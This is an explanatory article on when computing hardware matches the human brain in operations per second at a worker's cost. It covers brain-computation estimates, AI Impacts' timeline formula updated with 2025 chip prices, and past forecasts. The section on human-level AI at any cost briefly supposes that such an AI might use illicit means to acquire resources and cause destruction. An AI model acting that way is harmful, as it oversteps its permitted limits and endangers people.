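# Whether computers can match the brain before AI matches people, and how human-level AI bounds the date of large social change

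## What human-level hardware and human-level AI mean

Human-level hardware is computing hardware that performs as many operations per second as a human brain, at no more than the cost of a human worker. Forecasters have tried since at least the 1990s to predict when such machines will exist, hoping to infer from that date when artificial intelligence (AI) will match people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies how AI may develop, gives its own estimate in *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, revised 2020). The paper also makes two claims about what forecasters can and cannot infer from such a date.

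Human-level AI may not arrive at the same time as human-level hardware, because it also needs software, which may be worse or better than the brain's. If the software is worse, AI will need more than human-level hardware and will probably arrive later than that hardware does, but if the software is better, AI can arrive earlier.

The other claim, which AI Impacts makes in a parenthesis, is that the arrival of human-level AI sets "an upper bound for when some large changes in society" should come about. This means the changes should happen by the time human-level AI arrives, but they may happen earlier, because AI that still falls short of people in some respects might already change society a great deal. AI Impacts does not list the changes, and the word "some" leaves room for others that come later.

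### Hardware, software and compute

Hardware is the physical machine, such as the chips in a phone. Software, such as the phone's program for sorting photographs, determines what the machine does. Programmers write some software line by line. Engineers make most current AI software by running a learning procedure over many examples, which adjusts a large set of stored numbers until the system does its task well. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) counts these trained models as software too.

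The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Adding two prices, for example, takes one FLOP. A machine's speed in FLOP/s is the number of FLOP it performs each second. Carlsmith gives the example of the V100, a chip that sold for about $10,000 in 2020 and performs roughly 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s. People calculate much more slowly. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put a person's general-purpose calculating speed at less than one instruction per second.

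An estimate of the brain in FLOP/s therefore describes how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, including seeing, walking and talking, rather than how fast a person can do arithmetic. Published estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Carlsmith points out that such estimates do not depend on the brain working like a computer or performing anything resembling a FLOP. They also leave out other things a machine needs, such as enough memory and the ability to move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Carlsmith assumes that these resources are adequate, and warns that nobody can tell from a FLOP/s figure alone whether a particular computer could do a person's work.

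Running compute is the computation needed to operate a finished AI system, and training compute is the computation needed to produce it. A phone uses running compute when it labels a new photograph as a picture of a dog. The manufacturer used training compute earlier, when it ran the system over a large collection of pictures while the learning procedure corrected its mistakes. Training compute can be far larger than running compute. For example, Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as many. Human-level hardware concerns only running compute, because the comparison is with a brain at work.

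### From human-level hardware to human-level AI

AI Impacts calls software human-level if it can produce any behaviour a person can and uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does. A chess program that beats every grandmaster on a laptop is efficient, but it isn't human-level because it can only play chess. A program that could do everything a person does would also fall short if it needed a thousand times the brain's computation.

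Human-level hardware and human-level software together give human-level AI at no more than the cost of a human worker. Suppose the brain runs at B FLOP/s, one FLOP/s of hardware costs p per hour, and a human worker costs w per hour. Hardware is human-level once B × p is no more than w. If the software needs k operations for each operation the brain would need to produce the same behaviour, an AI that works at a person's pace costs k × B × p per hour. Human-level software has a k of 1 or less, so on human-level hardware the AI costs no more than w per hour.

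By the same arithmetic, the date of human-level hardware does little by itself to determine when AI becomes competitive with people. AI Impacts takes $100 an hour as a very rough figure for w. Suppose hardware has just reached human level. If the best software has a k of 100, the AI costs $10,000 an hour, and few employers will want it. If k is one hundredth, the AI costs $1 an hour, and it became competitive when hardware was still 100 times as expensive. A single k is a simplification, since real software is economical at some tasks and wasteful at others.

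The cost of a human also needs defining. AI Impacts refers at one point to the cost of "running a human brain", which might suggest food or energy, but its calculation uses a wage. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzles and games, gives both figures for the people who tried its games. The fee comes to about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, while the brain's energy, priced as electricity, comes to about 0.067 cents. The fee is about 19,000 times higher. For questions about work, the wage is the sensible choice because it is what an employer saves by using a machine.

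### Human-level at any cost and at human cost

AI Impacts (2014) defines human-level AI as AI that can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately. The AI usually doesn't have to look like a person, and it need not win over the few customers who insist on a human waiter. AI Impacts raises but does not resolve a harder case, in which machines replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If that does not count as human-level, machines could in principle replace all workers without human-level AI ever having arrived. If it does count, the term needs some other limit, because many existing machines already make things that buyers prefer to what a person could make.

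The more important ambiguity is price. An AI that does everything a person does for ten billion dollars a year is human-level in one common sense, but useless as a replacement for an office worker. AI Impacts therefore distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost, and applies them to different questions. The any-cost sense is relevant to how people will react to such a machine existing, and to whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction, because a single very expensive system is enough to raise both questions. The human-cost sense is relevant to machines replacing people in the labour market and to very fast economic growth. It also matters for an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and progress speeds up sharply, at least where developers pursue this legitimately and have to pay for it.

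Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people often conflate human-level AI at any cost with human-level AI at human cost only because they lack separate words for them. Grace (2015) writes in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that the any-cost version could plausibly come years before the human-cost version and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

On individual tests, AI can cost far more than a person, but the gap can close quickly. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1. It cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A year later, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, a result the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. The cost of using AI had fallen from about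 900 times the human cost to a little over twice the human cost.

Harder tests can make AI more expensive than people again. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player must work out without instructions. The run cost about $19,000, according to ARC Prize. That would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by people.

Puzzles and games are a small part of what people do, so these figures give no estimate of the delay for AI that can do everything. In 2014, AI Impacts thought it was hard to infer anything useful about that delay, even assuming hardware keeps getting cheaper. An early system might cost only a few orders of magnitude more per hour than a person but also work much more slowly, which would raise the cost of each finished task.

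### High-level machine intelligence

Surveys of AI researchers use a related milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' largest such survey, which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues took in October 2023. In the survey's definition, HLMI exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

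HLMI is thus a strict human-cost milestone, since the machines must be better and cheaper at every task. The closing instruction separates what machines could do from what people use them for. In the survey's questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry, a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. By this standard, HLMI could exist while most offices and factories still ran as before.

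Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the forecasts. The survey asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over all occupations, instead of all tasks. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap of about seventy years.

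Other forecasters use HLMI for different milestones. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser suggested defining it as a machine that can do 95% of the occupations in the official United States list as well as the median paid worker, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He added that someone interested in the job market should instead set the limit at the worker's cost. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence" and defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, with no condition on price. A predicted date for HLMI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

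### Why "human-level" would be far above human level

All of these definitions require more than the phrase "human-level" suggests. AI skills improve at different rates, so an AI will have every human skill only when the slowest to improve has caught up. By then, Grace argues, the others will be well past the human level. She gives the example that a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been far better than any person at arithmetic. In his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec wrote that computers were millions or billions of times better than people at calculation.

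Moravec had earlier compared growing computing power to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. When the water covers the last peak, the lowlands are already deep underwater. Muehlhauser makes the same point about definitions that require only a certain share of occupations. By the time a machine matches people at the last occupation needed to reach the threshold, it will probably be vastly better than they are at many or most of the others.

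One could instead call an AI human-level when it is worth as much as a person overall, even if it exceeds people at some skills and lacks others. AI Impacts rejects this definition because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. The group keeps the stricter definition but warns that what people predict about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets it. An AI that could do research and run a company would change society even if it failed the definition because it could not cook.

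### The hardware argument in five steps

The traditional way of turning the hardware date into a date for AI is older than most of these distinctions. In 2015 AI Impacts collected all the analyses of AI timelines that it could find, and about half of them extrapolated from hardware. Grace (2015), in *How AI timelines are estimated*, reduced them to a common pattern:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain performs.
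2. Extrapolate the falling price of computing hardware.
3. Find the date at which hardware equal to the brain becomes cheap, by some standard of cheapness.
4. Guess how much longer the software will take, and add that to the date.
5. Take the result as the forecast for human-level AI.

Moravec's 1998 paper is the classic example, though it does not follow the pattern at every point. For the first step, he scaled up from the retina to estimate about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. For the second, he used a century of price data. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War and every year by the late 1990s.

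He counted a computer as cheap if it cost $1,000. He thought the largest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when hiring a person cost so much less. He expected powerful enough computers to be available for $1,000 in the 2020s.

Moravec made no separate allowance for software. He thought AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and he blamed the field's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on computers whose power had barely grown. Yet his forecast for AI was later than his date for the hardware. He expected AI to match people in every ability within half a century, or by about 2048.

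## How much computation a human brain performs

Every later step of the hardware argument depends on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If the brain needs a thousand times as much as a forecaster assumed, human-level hardware is delayed by the time it takes the price of computation to fall a thousandfold. Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The many other published estimates, in various units, range from about 10¹² operations per second to 10⁴³.

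Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for his 2020 study and tried four ways of narrowing this range. One counts the signals that pass between brain cells. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already roughly do. The other two start from the brain's energy use and the amount of information it moves around. Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

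### What the brain can and cannot show

Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge over a river when there is only one older bridge to study. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough. A cleverer design might need far fewer, but studying the old bridge wouldn't show how many. Similarly, studying the brain can show that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough to do what people do, but not that it is the minimum.

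The minimum computation needed to match the brain's abilities may not be far below what the brain performs. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

Carlsmith thinks one can't say how many FLOP/s are equivalent to the brain, or how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge, without first saying what the number is for. "The FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" could mean the fewest FLOP/s that would do everything a brain does, by any method. It could mean the fewest for a program that also works somewhat as the brain does, in which case the answer depends on how close the resemblance has to be. It could also mean the number for a system that human engineers could find, or a rating like the one a manufacturer gives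 a chip.

The definition of human-level hardware leaves this open too, because "as many operations per second as a human brain" fits several of these meanings. Carlsmith asks the looser question of how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any task a brain can.

### Counting the signals between neurons

A neuron is a brain cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other neurons across junctions known as synapses. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and somewhere between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" estimates the computation needed to model this machinery. At its core is a multiplication:

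FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s. The high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The brain's energy use is evidence for an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, rather than the 100 that some older estimates assumed. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but each spike uses energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and estimated the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16. Recordings from living brains may exaggerate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

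The simplest model needs only one FLOP per spike. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that with a single addition. Carlsmith's upper value of 100 FLOP per spike leaves room for complications. Of the complications he found figures for, the largest is that a synapse's effect builds up and fades over some milliseconds, for which Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP.

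A model must also work out when each neuron fires. This can take a lot of computation even though the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives at most one spike a second. A simple model that uses 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes how charged particles flow in and out of the cell, would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more than the task requires.

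The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because neuroscientists disagree about how the brain learns. Several of the experts were comfortable with 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which leaves the total between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting a synapse's computation only when a spike arrives. If a model had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would take between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

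### Scaling up from the eye

Moravec avoided most of these details by estimating how much computation it would take to do the work of one piece of the brain. He chose the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which processes an image before sending it on through about a million nerve fibres. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations. He assumed ten detections a second for each fibre, roughly the rate at which separate pictures blur together for a human viewer. That makes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina. By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000, which gives his estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

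Both halves of this calculation are open to dispute. The retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates the path of moving objects, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps between points. Carlsmith also examined two neural networks trained to predict the retina's output. They would need about 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if scaled up to a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure.

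Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is no more certain, because the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which is used, Moravec's starting point gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵, and the neural networks give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence, because the networks' computation partly reflects design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary, and image-recognition systems do much more with larger pictures using a similar amount of computation.

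He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. An efficient image classifier needs about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is about as fast as people recognise them. Suppose that classifying images as well as a person takes 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the brain uses 1% of the visual cortex for this task. The visual cortex holds perhaps 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would use 0.01 to 0.1% of them. The whole brain would then perform 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

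Other guesses for the two unknowns give results from 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷. Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the largest adjustment, and he doubts that the comparison is meaningful.

### The energy limit

The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on the estimate, however the brain works. By Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, any machine that erases one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, this is about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits per second.

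Each FLOP on an ordinary computer turns two numbers into one, which erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, a computer that used as much energy as the brain could perform at most about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Real multiplier circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 512 for an 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

But the brain does not perform FLOP, and in principle a machine can compute while erasing very little information, by keeping enough to run each step backwards. Carlsmith explains the problem by returning to the bridge analogy. If every brick takes a pound of mortar, the mortar in an old brick bridge limits how many bricks it can contain, but the mortar in a steel bridge is a poor guide to how many bricks it would take to replace it.

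He still thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, mainly because the brain's parts use far more energy than the physical minimum. A single spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. That is a good reason to doubt that the brain gets many FLOPs' worth of useful work from that minimum amount of energy. But this argument relies more on biology than on physical limits, so the cap is less independent of neuroscience than it first appears.

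### From communication to computation

A large computer spends much of its time and energy moving data between its parts, and the brain apparently does too. Engineers measure this in supercomputers by having the machine search a huge random network of linked points. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links the machine follows each second. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) applies the measure to the brain by treating each neuron as a point, each synapse as a link and each spike at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second at each, the brain scores between 1.8×10¹³ and 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer at the time scored 2.3×10¹³.

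To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures in eight leading supercomputers, which performed a fairly steady 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio of computation to communication, it performs about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts presents the measure as a relatively independent check on estimates of computation, but it is only partly independent, because the mechanistic method also starts by multiplying synapses by firing rate. In effect, AI Impacts allows 500 to 600 FLOP per spike, compared with Carlsmith's 1 to 100, and takes its number from supercomputers instead of biology. The balance between computing and communicating in computers has also changed over time, so it is an uncertain guide to the balance in an evolved brain. The networks also differ, since a point in the test has about 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand.

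### Why the true figure could be higher

The most specific evidence for a higher figure concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. Dendrites can combine these signals in complicated ways before passing them to the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. They needed a seven-layer network, which takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, or 10²¹ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the simulation, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

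Carlsmith finds this result suggestive but gives it limited weight on its own. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network may well be possible, and the brain's work may not depend on such exact predictions.

There is also an argument that dendrites cannot add much computation, because their branches form a tree, which limits how many separate operations they can perform on a given set of inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one further operation to the sum takes 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs arrive on ten branches, each with its own operation, the total rises only to 1,120. The argument is weaker if the model has to recompute every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, because a hundred branches per neuron could then multiply the total by a hundred.

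Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue and change how whole groups of cells behave. These chemicals matter a great deal to what the brain does, but they act slowly and on many cells at once, and some are released rarely. By one estimate, a nerve ending fires about 400 times for each packet of a certain hormone it releases. The brain's other cells, glia, seem to process some information too. There are about as many glia as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Carlsmith concludes that none of this adds much to the brain's total computation, though he relies heavily on his impression that most neuroscientists regard these signals as secondary.

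The largest figures come from work on brain emulation, which aims to copy a brain's inner workings in software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed at different levels of detail. A model that tracks groups of neurons would need about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and one that tracks individual spiking neurons about 10¹⁸. Adding the cell's chemistry raises the figure to 10²⁵, and following the random behaviour of single molecules raises it to 10⁴³.

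Estimates for these levels span 28 orders of magnitude, mostly because each level includes more detail than the last. Participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation, who were far from a random sample, thought the necessary level lay somewhere between spiking neurons and cell chemistry. Human-level hardware needs to capture only the detail that affects how well the brain performs tasks, and nobody has shown that a machine must track molecules to do a task such as translating a letter.

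### Why it could be lower

Counting every synapse may also overestimate the brain's computation. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to do one job reliably. In local networks of thousands of neurons, activity often varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A computer, whose parts are much more reliable, might represent those ten quantities directly, without simulating each neuron. Carlsmith considered this the most important issue he had left unexplored.

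The mechanistic method can greatly overestimate a computer's capacity. The V100 chip has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors, each able to switch about 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might count each switch as one FLOP and estimate its capacity at 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Its actual capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less. Neurons are not transistors, so the size of this error does not apply to the brain, but an investigator who does not know how a machine works can easily count the wrong parts.

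The brain also evolved under constraints that engineers can avoid. It had to fit in a skull, run on 20 watts, grow from the instructions in a small genome and work with slow cells, and each change had to build on the existing design. Some of what the brain does may serve only to cope with these limits.

Cases of missing brain tissue are weaker evidence for a lower figure. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a few people born without one have reportedly kept most of their intelligence. But many of them have trouble controlling their movements, and a machine that matched the whole range of human abilities would need to do what the cerebellum does.

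Neuroscientists' limited understanding is clearest in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A map of their connections has existed since 1986, but as of 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Computing power was not the main obstacle, since even at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, a simulation would need only about 3×10¹² FLOP/s, a few per cent of what a single V100 performs.

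### Memory and bandwidth

FLOP/s figures leave out memory, which could require far more hardware than the arithmetic does. If the strength of each synapse takes about one byte to store, all the synapses in a brain take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. A V100 chip holds about 3×10¹⁰ bytes, so storing them would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 chips. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the synapses would have filled 10,000 terabytes, which he did not have, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

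Bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move data, gives the opposite impression. By Christiano's rough estimate, the brain moves about 10¹¹ bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10⁹ over long distances. A V100 moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3×10¹¹ to other chips. From bandwidth alone, one might guess that the brain computes no more than a single V100, or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. However, one would want thousands of V100s to match the brain's memory, and much of the data would then have to travel between chips, where it moves more slowly.

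### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that matching it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%. He relies most on the mechanistic method, and finds the arguments for estimates below its range more convincing than the arguments for estimates above it. He also says it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

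These probabilities are his personal judgements, and they leave a wide range, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to a million times that, 10²¹. The Fugaku supercomputer of 2020, at about 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was fast enough for the figures he finds most plausible, but would be far too slow if the highest estimates based on dendrites or the retina were right.

| Basis of the estimate | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
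|---|---|---|
| Spikes at synapses | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Moravec's retina | 10⁹ calculations per second for the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Neural-network models of the retina | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex | An image classifier at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹³ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| Energy limit | 20 watts at body temperature | Ceilings from 10¹⁹ to 7×10²¹ |
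| Edge traversals (AI Impacts) | 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS | 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ |
| A neural network for every neuron | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron | 10²¹ |
| Emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | From groups of neurons to single molecules | 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ |

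## When brain-equivalent hardware becomes as cheap as a human worker

To turn an estimate of the brain's computation into a date, a forecaster also needs the price of computing hardware and the rate at which that price falls. AI Impacts combined them in 2017 in a short formula:

T = log(H/C) / log(R)

T is the number of years until hardware reaches human level. H is the number of FLOP/s a dollar must buy before hardware can compete with a person, C is the number a dollar buys today, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. If H is eight times C, and C doubles every year, then T is 3. A negative T means that hardware has already reached human level.

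### The forecast from 2017

AI Impacts calculated H for a worker paid $100 an hour. Computing hardware often lasts about three years, or 26,000 hours, so an employer could pay up to $2.6 million for a machine that replaced that worker. The group estimated the brain's computing performance at 1 to 34×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, based on its comparison with supercomputers. Dividing this by $2.6 million gives an H of 0.4 to 13×10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

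The calculation assumes the machine works day and night. A person on a 40-hour week works about 6,200 hours in three years, and a machine useful only during those hours would be worth about a quarter as much.

The 2017 value of C was 0.3×10⁹ to 30×10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar. This range comes from AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, later updated), which put the price of 10⁹ FLOP/s at between $0.03 and $3. The lowest price was for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many similar calculations at once, and assumed they ran at their theoretical top speed. A leading supercomputer cost about $3 for the same speed. AI Impacts left out computers rented from Amazon because they cost about $158 per 10⁹ FLOP/s.

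The growth rate was also uncertain. AI Impacts found that the price of the cheapest hardware had recently been falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The slowest of these rates gives an R of 1.16, or 16% growth a year, and the fastest gives 1.78.

The earliest and latest dates come from these two calculations:

log(0.4×10¹⁰ / 30×10⁹) / log(1.16) = −14 years

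log(13×10¹⁰ / 0.3×10⁹) / log(1.16) = 41 years

Counting from 2017, this puts the arrival of human-level hardware between 2003 and 2058. Both ends of the range use the slow growth rate, because slower growth moves the date further from the present in either direction. If hardware has already passed the threshold, slower growth means it did so longer ago. With an R of 1.78, the same values of H and C give a range of only about −3.5 to 10.5 years, or roughly 2014 to 2028.

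AI Impacts warned that the width of such a range does not mean much, because it comes from combining the extremes of several rough intervals. Using a full probability distribution for each quantity, the group got a range of −14 to 22 years, or −31 to 99 years with a much wider set of brain estimates. It weighted the narrower brain estimates at 60% and the wider ones at 40%, and concluded that there was a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would arrive later. It said it was not confident in these numbers.

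T depends only on the ratio of H to C, so a tenfold error has the same effect wherever it occurs. If the brain needs ten times as much computation, or the worker earns a tenth as much, the date moves by four years at the fast growth rate and by about 16 at the slow one. Forecasters could easily misjudge the brain's computation by a factor of a thousand, though an error that large is unlikely for a typical wage.

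### The same calculation with 2025 prices

Much better price data now exist. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought in each quarter since 2023. It measures performance in bit-operations per second, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so that it can compare chips whose makers quote speeds for different number formats. By the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 1.4×10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 9×10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI.

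This is more than 20 times the lower value of H and about two thirds of the upper one. Epoch AI does not compare its prices with the brain, but the AI Impacts formula allows the comparison. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, so T runs from about −8 years to 1 year, counted from the end of 2025. Chips became cheap enough around 2018 if the brain performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and should become cheap enough at about the end of 2026 if it performs 3.4×10¹⁷.

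The 2018 date assumes that prices were falling at the same rate before Epoch AI's series begins, which they probably were. Nvidia's GB300 chip, which buyers were getting in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100, launched in 2016. That is also an improvement of about 49% a year.

The later date is too close to call. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, still puts growth at 49% a year, but its price data stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also found that growth was only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then sped up to roughly a doubling every year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 6% a year, the last 1.5-fold improvement would take about seven years, compared with about one year at 49%.

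Some buyers also get much more for their money than the average. Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6×10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or more than 2×10¹¹ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is above the whole range for H. But this figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and outside customers would probably pay more.

If AI Impacts was right about the brain's computing power, human-level hardware probably arrived within a few years of its forecast, early in the period to which it gave a 45% chance. For the date to fall after 2040, the brain would have to compute much more than AI Impacts estimated, or hardware prices would have to fall much more slowly. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, $100 an hour would buy about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP/s by 2040.

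### A machine for $1,000 or $1 million

The date can shift by more than a decade depending on what price a forecaster considers cheap for hardware. Moravec set that price at $1,000, whereas Grace (2015) expected somebody to build an AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million. She reasoned that a computer is worth roughly that much if it lasts three years and does the work of someone paid about $50 an hour.

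Grace could not see why Moravec had chosen a figure as low as $1,000. Even if a machine at that price worked only 40 hours a week for a few years, it would cost about 16 cents an hour. A person doing the same work earns at least several hundred times more, so an employer would have good reason to buy a machine long before it became that cheap. Moravec's figure might suit a household robot better, since he was also interested in when home computers would match the brain, but he does not explain it that way.

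The two thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. If prices fall tenfold every four years, they are 12 years apart. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, as Epoch AI found, the gap is about 17 years. At the slowest rate AI Impacts considered, it is nearly half a century.

Grace and Moravec reached such different dates from similar data because they used different price thresholds. Grace converted Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second into about 3×10¹³ FLOP/s and priced it at $3 an hour in 2015. On that basis, brain-equivalent hardware had become cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Moravec's graph, which assumed a $1,000 machine, reached brain-equivalent computing around 2020.

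### How earlier forecasts fared

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked when the world's best supercomputers would match the brain, whatever they cost. The fastest machine in December 1997 performed 1.5×10¹² operations per second, and he assumed that this speed would double every 12 to 18 months. He expected supercomputers to reach Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁴ operations per second, between 2004 and 2008. He expected them to reach a higher estimate between 2015 and 2024: 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would allow each neuron to be simulated separately.

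Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10¹⁴ operations per second by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in a postscript, and Fugaku reached about 4×10¹⁷ in 2020. But these supercomputers were far too expensive to replace a worker. Bostrom mentioned one that ran at 3×10¹² operations per second and cost $94 million, or about $3,600 an hour over three years. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another ten years for access to machines that matched the brain.

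Moravec later became less optimistic about his predicted date, the 2020s. Grace reports that by 2009 he expected closing the gap to take another 20 or 30 years, apparently because he thought costs had been falling more slowly since 1990.

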